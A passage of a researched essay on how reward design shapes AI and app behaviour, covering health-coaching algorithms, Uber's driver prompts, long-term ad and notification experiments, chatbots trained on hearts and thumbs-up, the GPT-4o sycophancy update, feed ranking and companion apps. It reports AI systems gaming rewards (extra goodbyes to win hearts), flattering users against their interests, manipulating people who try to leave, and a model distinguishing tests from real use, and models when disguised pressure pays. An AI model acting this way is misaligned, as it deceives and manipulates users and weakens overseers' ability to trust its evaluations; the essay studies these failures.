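Thirteen people are far too few to establish that empathy makes people walk more. But if the effect is real, a system trained to increase steps would learn to use an emotional tone that its users neither notice nor prefer. *Bloom* suggests that the choice of reward could matter even more. Rewarding a system for time in the app would have strongly encouraged it to keep people chatting, while rewarding it for steps would have given it almost no incentive to do so.

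There is little other evidence on how such chatbots affect behaviour. Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, reviewed 13 studies and found that only three had measured activity objectively. In one of those three, with 66 people, a chatbot that joked raised step counts more than a similar chatbot that didn't, so tone can apparently affect how much people walk. Researchers more often ask which messages people like. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, for instance, 68% of 632 people preferred a language model's messages to those of human experts. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a forthcoming trial that combines reinforcement learning with a language model.

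### Prompts that keep drivers working

Employers also have an interest in this method. The best-documented case is Uber, whose drivers decide when to stop work. When a driver in Florida started to log off just after 7 a.m. on New Year's Day 2016, Uber sent him a message headed "Make it to $330", telling him he was $10 short and asking if he was sure he wanted to go offline. The button to keep driving was already highlighted. Truth on the Market's *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers* (2017) reproduces this account from a New York Times investigation.

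Uber's message used an arbitrary target, but The Ladders, a careers website, links it to a 1997 study which found that New York taxi drivers tend to set themselves a daily income target and go home when they reach it. The Ladders also describes a prompt based on the company's own data. Uber's analysts noticed that drivers who had completed 25 rides were much less likely to quit, so the app began congratulating new drivers on being "almost halfway there", towards a goal they had never set. Male managers also adopted female personas because drivers seemed to engage more with them, according to Privacy International's *Uber uses psychological manipulation to keep drivers at the wheel*.

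In these cases, people rather than algorithms learned what worked. Fortune (2017), also drawing on the Times, reported that Uber had employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment on drivers' behaviour. They tried prompts, looked at what drivers did and kept what worked. The walking programs follow the same process daily, but Uber's staff did it manually and more slowly. The incentive is much the same, and people can invent a new persona or a new goal, which gives them far more options than any of the health algorithms had.

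Ride-hailing companies use reinforcement learning, but in the documented example it matches drivers with passengers rather than choosing messages. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) describes an algorithm at Lyft, Uber's competitor, that learns which driver to send to which passenger while the service is running. It cut the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13% and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. The algorithm affects what drivers earn, but it cannot flatter them or urge them to stay on the road, because it can only choose matches. None of these accounts describes software that learned by itself what to tell a driver who wants to go home. To build such software, a company would mainly have to let a bandit algorithm choose the text on the log-off screen and reward it for extra minutes of driving.

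## Whether lost motivation would teach the system to stop

A driver who sees "Make it to $330" whenever she tries to log off may drive a little longer that night but gradually come to hate the app. If the pressure crowds out her motivation, she will drive less in later months, and a system rewarded for her driving will receive less reward. This gives some reason to hope that a well-trained system would learn to avoid pressure that destroys motivation.

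### A model of pressure and its cost

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this argument works. Without pressure, a person produces 100 units of work a day. A day of pressure adds 10 units that day but permanently lowers her baseline by 1 unit, starting the next day.

A system scored on one day always applies pressure, because it gains 10 units and the loss comes later. Over n days, constant pressure changes total output by

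10n − n(n − 1)/2

| Days of constant pressure | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 |
| 10 | +55 |
| 20 | +10 |
| 21 | 0 |
| 30 | −135 |
| 90 | −3,105 |

Constant pressure therefore beats no pressure for up to 20 days and breaks even at 21.

A system that plans can also choose when to apply pressure. Pressure today adds 10 units today and removes 1 unit from each later day, so a planner with a fixed end date applies it when fewer than 10 days remain after that day. In a 60-day program, it would leave the person alone for 50 days and pressure her for the last ten, gaining 55 units. She would finish with a baseline 10 units lower, but losses after the program ended would not count against the system's reward.

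Many systems have no end date and instead use a *discount factor*, which sets how much each day's reward counts relative to the day before. With a factor of 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for 90% of today's, and the next day's for 81%. Losing one unit a day from tomorrow then lowers the total by 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units. Pressure gains 10 units, so using it increases total reward. With a factor of 0.95, the same daily loss adds up to 19 units, so pressure reduces total reward. The best policy switches at a factor of about 0.909, even if nothing about the person changes.

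The model's assumption that lost motivation never returns may be too optimistic. If people regained a tenth of the remaining loss each day, the losses from one day of pressure would add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units, so even a system that valued all future days equally would only break even. If recovery were faster, it would apply pressure every day. There is little evidence on how long adults take to recover.

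### Why daily comparisons miss the loss

A system can learn to avoid a loss only if the loss is detectable in its training data. Suppose a program decides at random each morning whether to apply pressure, and has applied it on 20 of the last 40 days. The person's baseline has fallen by 20 units on both kinds of day, so when the program compares them, pressure still seems to add 10 units. Measuring the reward against the previous day, as in the diabetes program, makes the loss even harder to detect, because the previous day's output has fallen too.

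Researchers who build health programs know about this problem. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) warn that an algorithm focused on immediate reward might send too many activity suggestions, because these tend to help at first but do harm later. But planning further ahead makes the algorithm's estimates noisier and slows its learning, and users may lose interest before it has learned anything. As a compromise, their algorithm tracks a "dosage" of recent messages, which falls by 5% at each decision and rises by one when the program has sent a message. It uses this dosage to estimate how much another message would reduce future rewards.

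*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a toothbrushing program with a penalty set by hand. The penalty is subtracted from the reward if the program messages someone who has recently received messages at more than about 80% of opportunities, or 50% for people who already brush well. Both designs count messages but don't measure their tone. If such a system could also choose the tone, a penalty per message might lead it to send fewer but harsher messages.

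ADAPT, a nine-month trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, will reward its algorithm for something closer to motivation than step counts. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward, which comes from a weekly survey of how people feel about being active. The model also includes a path by which badly timed suggestions make the app seem less useful, which worsens results in later weeks. The survey provides little data, because 12 decisions share one score and people do not always respond.

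Planning ahead may not be worth this trouble for everyone. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients whose willingness to follow advice changed with each request and each time they complied. Complying could tire patients or build a habit. Short-sighted choices were good enough for some patients, but others did much better under an algorithm that planned ahead.

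### What companies found when they waited

Companies can measure slow losses by treating the same people the same way for months. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, did this on Google's search page to measure "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads gradually stop clicking on any ads. On a given day, they compared two groups who saw the same altered ads. One group had seen them every day, while the other had previously seen the ordinary page almost every time, so a difference in clicking had to come from the long exposure. In the model above, the same comparison on the 20th day of pressure would show a gap of 19 units.

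Hohnhold and colleagues also showed both groups the same page after the test ended and checked whether they still behaved differently, much as Deci watched his students after the payments stopped. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years because of the results, whereas a short test might have supported showing more ads. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

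Meta found something similar with notifications. In a year-long experiment, its data scientists sent some Facebook users only a few notifications. Use fell at first, gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number, according to their 2022 post, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collect further results from workshops with people who work on such platforms. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest single experiment, which varied the number of audio ads for almost 35 million listeners on the music service Pandora over 21 months.

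| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Use fell | Use was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality filters, including one for clickbait | Views rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
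| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users rose by 7% | Daily users were still up by 2.5% |
| Pandora played 1% more ads | Listening fell by about 0.02% | Listening fell by about 0.07% |

The first three cases support the hopeful argument because the better policy depended on when the company measured, but they may be unusual. The 26 experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that published work exaggerates reversals because they are more interesting. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts named a few exceptions, such as changes to content quality and games that aggressively push players to spend money. However, companies run few long experiments and tend to stop the obviously bad ones early, so the evidence that reversals are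 rare is also limited.

A long-run loss can also be too small to make the system stop. At Pandora, one extra ad per hour, an increase of about 28%, eventually reduced listening by 2.1%, so listeners would still have heard roughly 25% more ads in total. If each ad earned the same amount, a system rewarded for ad income would have kept adding them, even though the eventual drop in listening was three times what a one-month test would have found.

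*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Twitter's test of a system that planned ahead. A system with a discount factor of zero, which counts only immediate rewards, will always send a notification, because people can't open one they never receive. Twitter's alternative predicted how a run of opened or ignored notifications would affect the next one, and held some back. Over 33 days, its best version sent 5.8% fewer notifications than Twitter's existing rule, and people opened a larger share of them. The number of people using Twitter each day rose by 0.20%. But sending everything, up to a daily limit, raised that number by 0.41% to 0.50%, so a system rewarded for daily users over that month would have learned to do that instead. Facebook's experience suggests that 33 days may have been too short for the full harm to appear.

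More recent reports from Instagram also support sending fewer notifications. Meta (2022) says that it sent substantially fewer, without lowering engagement, by targeting people whose behaviour the notifications would change. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes another cut that raised the click rate, but this is weaker evidence, since dropping the notifications least likely to be clicked should raise the click rate even if nobody was tired of them. None of these experiments tested guilt, flattery or criticism, so they are better evidence for the general point about waiting than for any claim about emotional pressure.

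### Losses that never reach the reward

Even a system trained to maximize long-term reward will not learn to avoid a loss that its reward does not count, such as the lost output of people who quit. Suppose pressure drives away 20 of 100 people and raises the output of each remaining person from 100 units to 105. Total output falls from 10,000 units to 8,400, but average output per active person rises, so a system rewarded for that average would learn to apply more pressure.

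In the Pandora experiment, about 40% of the fall in listening came from people who had stopped using the service by the final month, and another 42% from people listening on fewer days. Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days people did use it, so a system scored on hours per active day would have registered less than a fifth of the fall. Goli and colleagues add that the listeners most sensitive to ads may leave first, making those who remain look more tolerant than the original group.

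Training data can leave out the same people. O'Brien and colleagues excluded from their model of Twitter users those who had received very few notifications in the first half of the data, including people whom notifications could not reach. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can mean a patient has disengaged, so a program should not treat it as neutral. Recording zero output for every day after someone quits would correct the reward in the example above.

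That correction fails if an employer can easily replace workers. In the model, ten days of pressure gain 55 units before the accumulated losses make further pressure unprofitable. If recruiting and training a new worker costs less than 55 units are worth, the employer gains by pressuring each worker for ten days and then replacing her. A system rewarded for the output of the whole workforce could learn to do this however far ahead it planned, because a worker's lost motivation no longer reduces output once she is replaced.

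Lost motivation can also reduce the quality of work instead of the quantity, as in the lacrosse experiment. If only half of the lost effort shows up in what the system counts, the discounted future loss from a day's pressure, at a discount factor of 0.95, falls from 19 units to 9.5, and applying pressure again gains the system more reward than it loses.

Measuring over a longer period does not help if the measure is wrong. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed people celebrity videos urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos, and so showed them more of these videos. A system rewarded for long-run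 use would earn more reward from this campaign even if its users slept less.

Companies often cannot wait for long-run results, so they train on early signs that have predicted those results in the past. An expert quoted by Sigerson and colleagues described how this can go wrong. If people who return on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can increase day-7 returns by sending a notification every seven days, but those returns then stop predicting activity on day 60.

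### Pressure that people do not notice

If crowding out depends on people feeling controlled, pressure they don't recognise might damage their motivation less. Suppose the system in the model can also send a disguised message, which adds only 8 units on the day it is sent but lowers the baseline by 0.3 units instead of 1.

| Message | Value to a system scored on one day | Value with a discount factor of 0.95 |
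|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Open pressure | +10 | 10 − 19 = −9 |
| Disguised pressure | +8 | 8 − 5.7 = +2.3 |

The short-sighted system uses open pressure, which the person can at least see and complain about. The patient one gives up open pressure, as the hopeful argument implies, but replaces it with disguised pressure. In the call-centre experiment, falsely attributing an AI's feedback to managers raised collections, which suggests that a disguise can benefit an employer.

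Gradual changes might also be harder to notice. Pandora phased in its extra ads over six weeks in case a sudden increase was jarring, and the effect on listening took 12 to 15 months to settle. Goli and colleagues suggest that people may need time to notice subtle changes. They did not compare fast and slow increases, but if slow ones delay the reaction, much of the loss could fall beyond a system's planning horizon.

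People may also discover the disguise. If a person discovered one disguised message in fifty, and each discovery permanently lowered their baseline by 10 units, the expected loss would rise by 3.8 units and the disguise would no longer be worthwhile. A system would learn this only if discoveries were common enough to appear in its training data.

Crowding out can therefore restrain a system if people recognise the pressure and their reaction lowers the system's reward within its planning horizon. For this to happen, they must stay in the data or count as a loss when they leave, they must be expensive to replace, and their resentment must affect something the system measures. If people react only to pressure they recognise, a system with a longer planning horizon can earn more reward by making the pressure harder to recognise.

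## Chatbots trained on hearts and thumbs-up

People enjoy flattery, so they may not recognise it as pressure. It is also the tactic one would expect from a system rewarded for approval. A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on ordinary users' reactions, and both got behaviour they did not want.

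### From a heart to a reward signal

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how the company turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted which new users would still be active in their second week. If a user's rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to come back.

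Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be useless despite being right about 99.9% of the time. Meta therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. A reward model trained on these examples learned to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The labels counted every reply without a heart as a negative, although most people who leave no heart may be satisfied.

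The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot closely predicted the change in hearts when real users tried each version, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Choosing versions this way could by itself favour behaviour that wins hearts, even if nobody trained a chatbot on them. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

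In the main experiment, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

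| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Hearts and safety scores were negatively correlated, but tripling the weight on hearts did not increase safety violations any further. Helpfulness fell even though helpful replies tended to get more hearts. Han and colleagues explain that the more training pushes towards hearts, the less it can improve anything else.

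### A warmer tone and too many goodbyes

Most visibly, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment is good evidence that the reward caused these changes. A gushing tone merely copied from human text should have been equally strong in all three versions.

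The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation as a friendly sign-off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the share of replies containing "bye" nearly quadrupled at the highest weight. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. In another, the chatbot said goodbye over and over to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one.

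This exploits an emotional habit, since users send a heart to express warmth when saying goodbye, and the system says goodbye early to get one. The case is mild because users can see the goodbye, it does little more than annoy them, and developers can find the problem by counting how often a word appears. A reward for time spent would have discouraged the behavior.

Many users who leave a heart at a farewell have already decided to go, so an unprompted goodbye might raise the reward model's score without earning more hearts from users. Even if every extra "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart, total hearts would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the tone.

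It is harder to tell whether the new tone did any harm. The researchers examined the tone by reading replies and using software that rates how positive a text is, and they acknowledge that these methods can miss subtler changes. For example, a reply that warmly agreed with a user's mistake would look much like any other cheerful reply.

### The GPT-4o update

A more serious problem began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

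OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used newer training data and changed the memory feature, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users.

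The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used the chatbot. If flattery improves ratings, a chatbot that has learned from ratings to flatter will also do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were useful because they did not judge the chatbot by these measures.

OpenAI knows these events firsthand, but its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is more tentative. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback likely amplified the shift, since it can favour agreeable replies. The other changes may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally.

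To establish the cause, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without the new signal, as Meta did with hearts. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its account. It had been more definite in its first statement, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said there that learning from thumbs ratings was part of its usual method, so what was new in April was probably the form or strength of the signal rather than the use of ratings.

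OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. It also said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users looked good.

### How a slight preference grows

Training can produce a lot of flattery even if raters like it only a little. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research in which people comparing replies were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens when a chatbot trains on such preferences.

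In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that every reply agreeing with a user's false belief scores d more than every reply correcting it. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

If a chatbot agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training and d is 0.5, it will agree 41% of the time after training with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 4. The raters' bias is the same in both cases. A chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time before training would reach 7% at β = 4, so a model that already gets the facts right consistently has some protection.

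Testing a lightly trained chatbot can mislead a developer because real replies vary in quality. Replies that correct the user may score higher on average, while a few especially charming replies that agree with the user score highest. Light training would then make the chatbot less sycophantic, but strong training would make it more sycophantic by favouring those few replies. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

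### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

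Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return.

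In another of the experiments, people read replies about imagined conflicts, some in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. If this holds more generally, Meta's extra cheerfulness was less dangerous than GPT-4o's readiness to validate people. People trusted replies less when told that an AI, rather than a human, had written them, but the replies influenced their judgement just as much.

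However, these experiments compared chatbots that endorsed users with chatbots that disapproved, so part of the difference could come from the benefits of being challenged. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that flattery may distort judgement less than Cheng and colleagues' figures imply, though the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

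Ibrahim and colleagues also followed people for three weeks, during which those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effect is small, but it occurred among ordinary users, and ratings of individual replies would not have detected it.

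### Why people rate them highly

People seem to like sycophantic chatbots for the company more than for the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not for practical information.

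Some users also mistake agreement for impartiality. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Such users may give a thumbs-up to a reply that felt like good advice only because it flattered them.

Users who notice the flattery can react badly to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. Some people wrote that they could no longer trust its evaluations, and some lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health. Only about 1.29% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, so this reaction may be too rare to offset the immediate gain in approval from flattery.

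### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of its chatbot, Claude, had rated. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or writing all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

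When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, but ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm mainly when they have noticed it. But they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind occurred less than once per thousand.

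In a January 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could create "problematic incentives", and that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term interests. They add that human feedback is still central to training chatbots, although developers now combine it with other methods, such as synthetic data based on written principles.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies made little difference to how likely the chosen ones were to take over the user's judgement. So the reward model neither strongly favoured this behaviour, as users' raw ratings seemed to, nor discouraged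 it. The researchers recommend rewards that explicitly account for people's ability to think and act for themselves.

### Sycophancy in newer models

The chatbots Cheng and colleagues tested include GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, did much better on tests of sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a score of 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scores of 5.2 and 4.0, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it also introduced a test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

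Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its earlier Opus 4.1, according to an online fact-check of the company's claims, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, covered users' well-being among other things and gave mixed results compared with its predecessor.

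These figures show that developers can reduce sycophancy even though users tend to reward it. They are less useful for comparing companies, because a percentage reduction depends on the test and on how sycophantic the earlier model was. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but a model that behaves differently when tested could flatter users more than its test scores suggest. Trials with real users, like those of GPT-5, largely avoid this problem if they measure sycophancy directly instead of counting thumbs-up.

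## Social feeds and companion apps that seek longer use

A reward for time spent, unlike a reward for approval, can favour messages that annoy people, as long as those people keep using the product. Social feeds used such rewards long before chatbots did, and researchers have measured how one of these feeds affected users' anger.

### Anger in a ranked feed

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or stay on a post for at least two minutes. A feed like this doesn't generate posts, so it can affect people's emotions only through which posts it selects.

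In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all twenty in random order. The researchers needed the second set to rule out that some feeds were angry simply because their users followed angry people.

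The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. Among political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. The selected tweets also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17).

Readers felt slightly happier (0.12) with the ranking, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back. The ranking seems to have favoured emotional posts in general.

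Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less than those in the other set (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Rewarding engagement can therefore favour political posts that anger people and that they say they don't want.

Ranking posts by what people say they want can still show them attacks on their opponents. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because there was less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users apparently didn't mind reading it. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to re-rank, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

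The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, which may fade. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other party. But these experiments cannot detect whether writers become angrier over time because the algorithm rewards them with readers.

### Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations

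*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of engagement rewards on Chai, an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The underlying model was GPT-J, which is small by today's standards. The researchers had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it bland.

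For each user message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and a reward model picked the one to send. The reward model had learned from millions of past replies, each labelled by what the user did next. The chatbot itself did not change, so the reward model could only favour tactics the chatbot already used some of the time.

The researchers compared three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none. Each version predicted something different about the user.

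| Prediction used as the reward | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the rewards compared, the one for longer conversations lengthened them most but did the least to bring people back. People ask for a different reply when they are dissatisfied, so rewarding a system for avoiding such requests is closer to rewarding it for approval. Rewarding time spent can therefore encourage different behaviour from rewarding return visits, and a company that wants people to return might do better by pleasing them than by prolonging each conversation.

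Rewarding longer conversations can also train a system to resist goodbyes. In Irvine and colleagues' best set-up, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. A polite answer to a goodbye usually ends the conversation, so it would count as a failure, while a reply that made the user write back twice would count as a success, whether the user was curious, sorry or annoyed. The researchers measured engagement but not manipulation, so their results do not establish whether the reward model learned to favour replies that resist goodbyes.

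Developers of later systems trained the chatbot itself for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed using reward models of engagement and reinforcement learning. In week-long tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. During the project, the share of instructions the models followed also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have talked to them more partly because they were better chatbots. A week is also too short to detect users gradually tiring of a tactic.

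Developers can also train AI systems on simulated engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that uses records from a short-video platform to predict how a particular person will react to a video. The researchers then trained a second model to recommend products and places, with the simulator's predicted star ratings as its reward. This system doesn't hold conversations, and a star rating measures approval rather than time spent, but the researchers designed the reward so that developers could substitute other kinds of engagement.

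Simulation makes it easier for an AI system to learn manipulation. The system could test five different farewells on a simulated person in the same starting mood, which isn't possible with a real person because the first farewell changes their mood. It could also try many kinds of emotional pressure without any real user noticing or complaining. Whether the tactics then worked on real people would depend on how accurate the simulator was.

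### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The best evidence on emotional pressure in companion apps concerns what happens when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that in three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest, so a tactic that responds to goodbyes would mostly reach the heaviest users.

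The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

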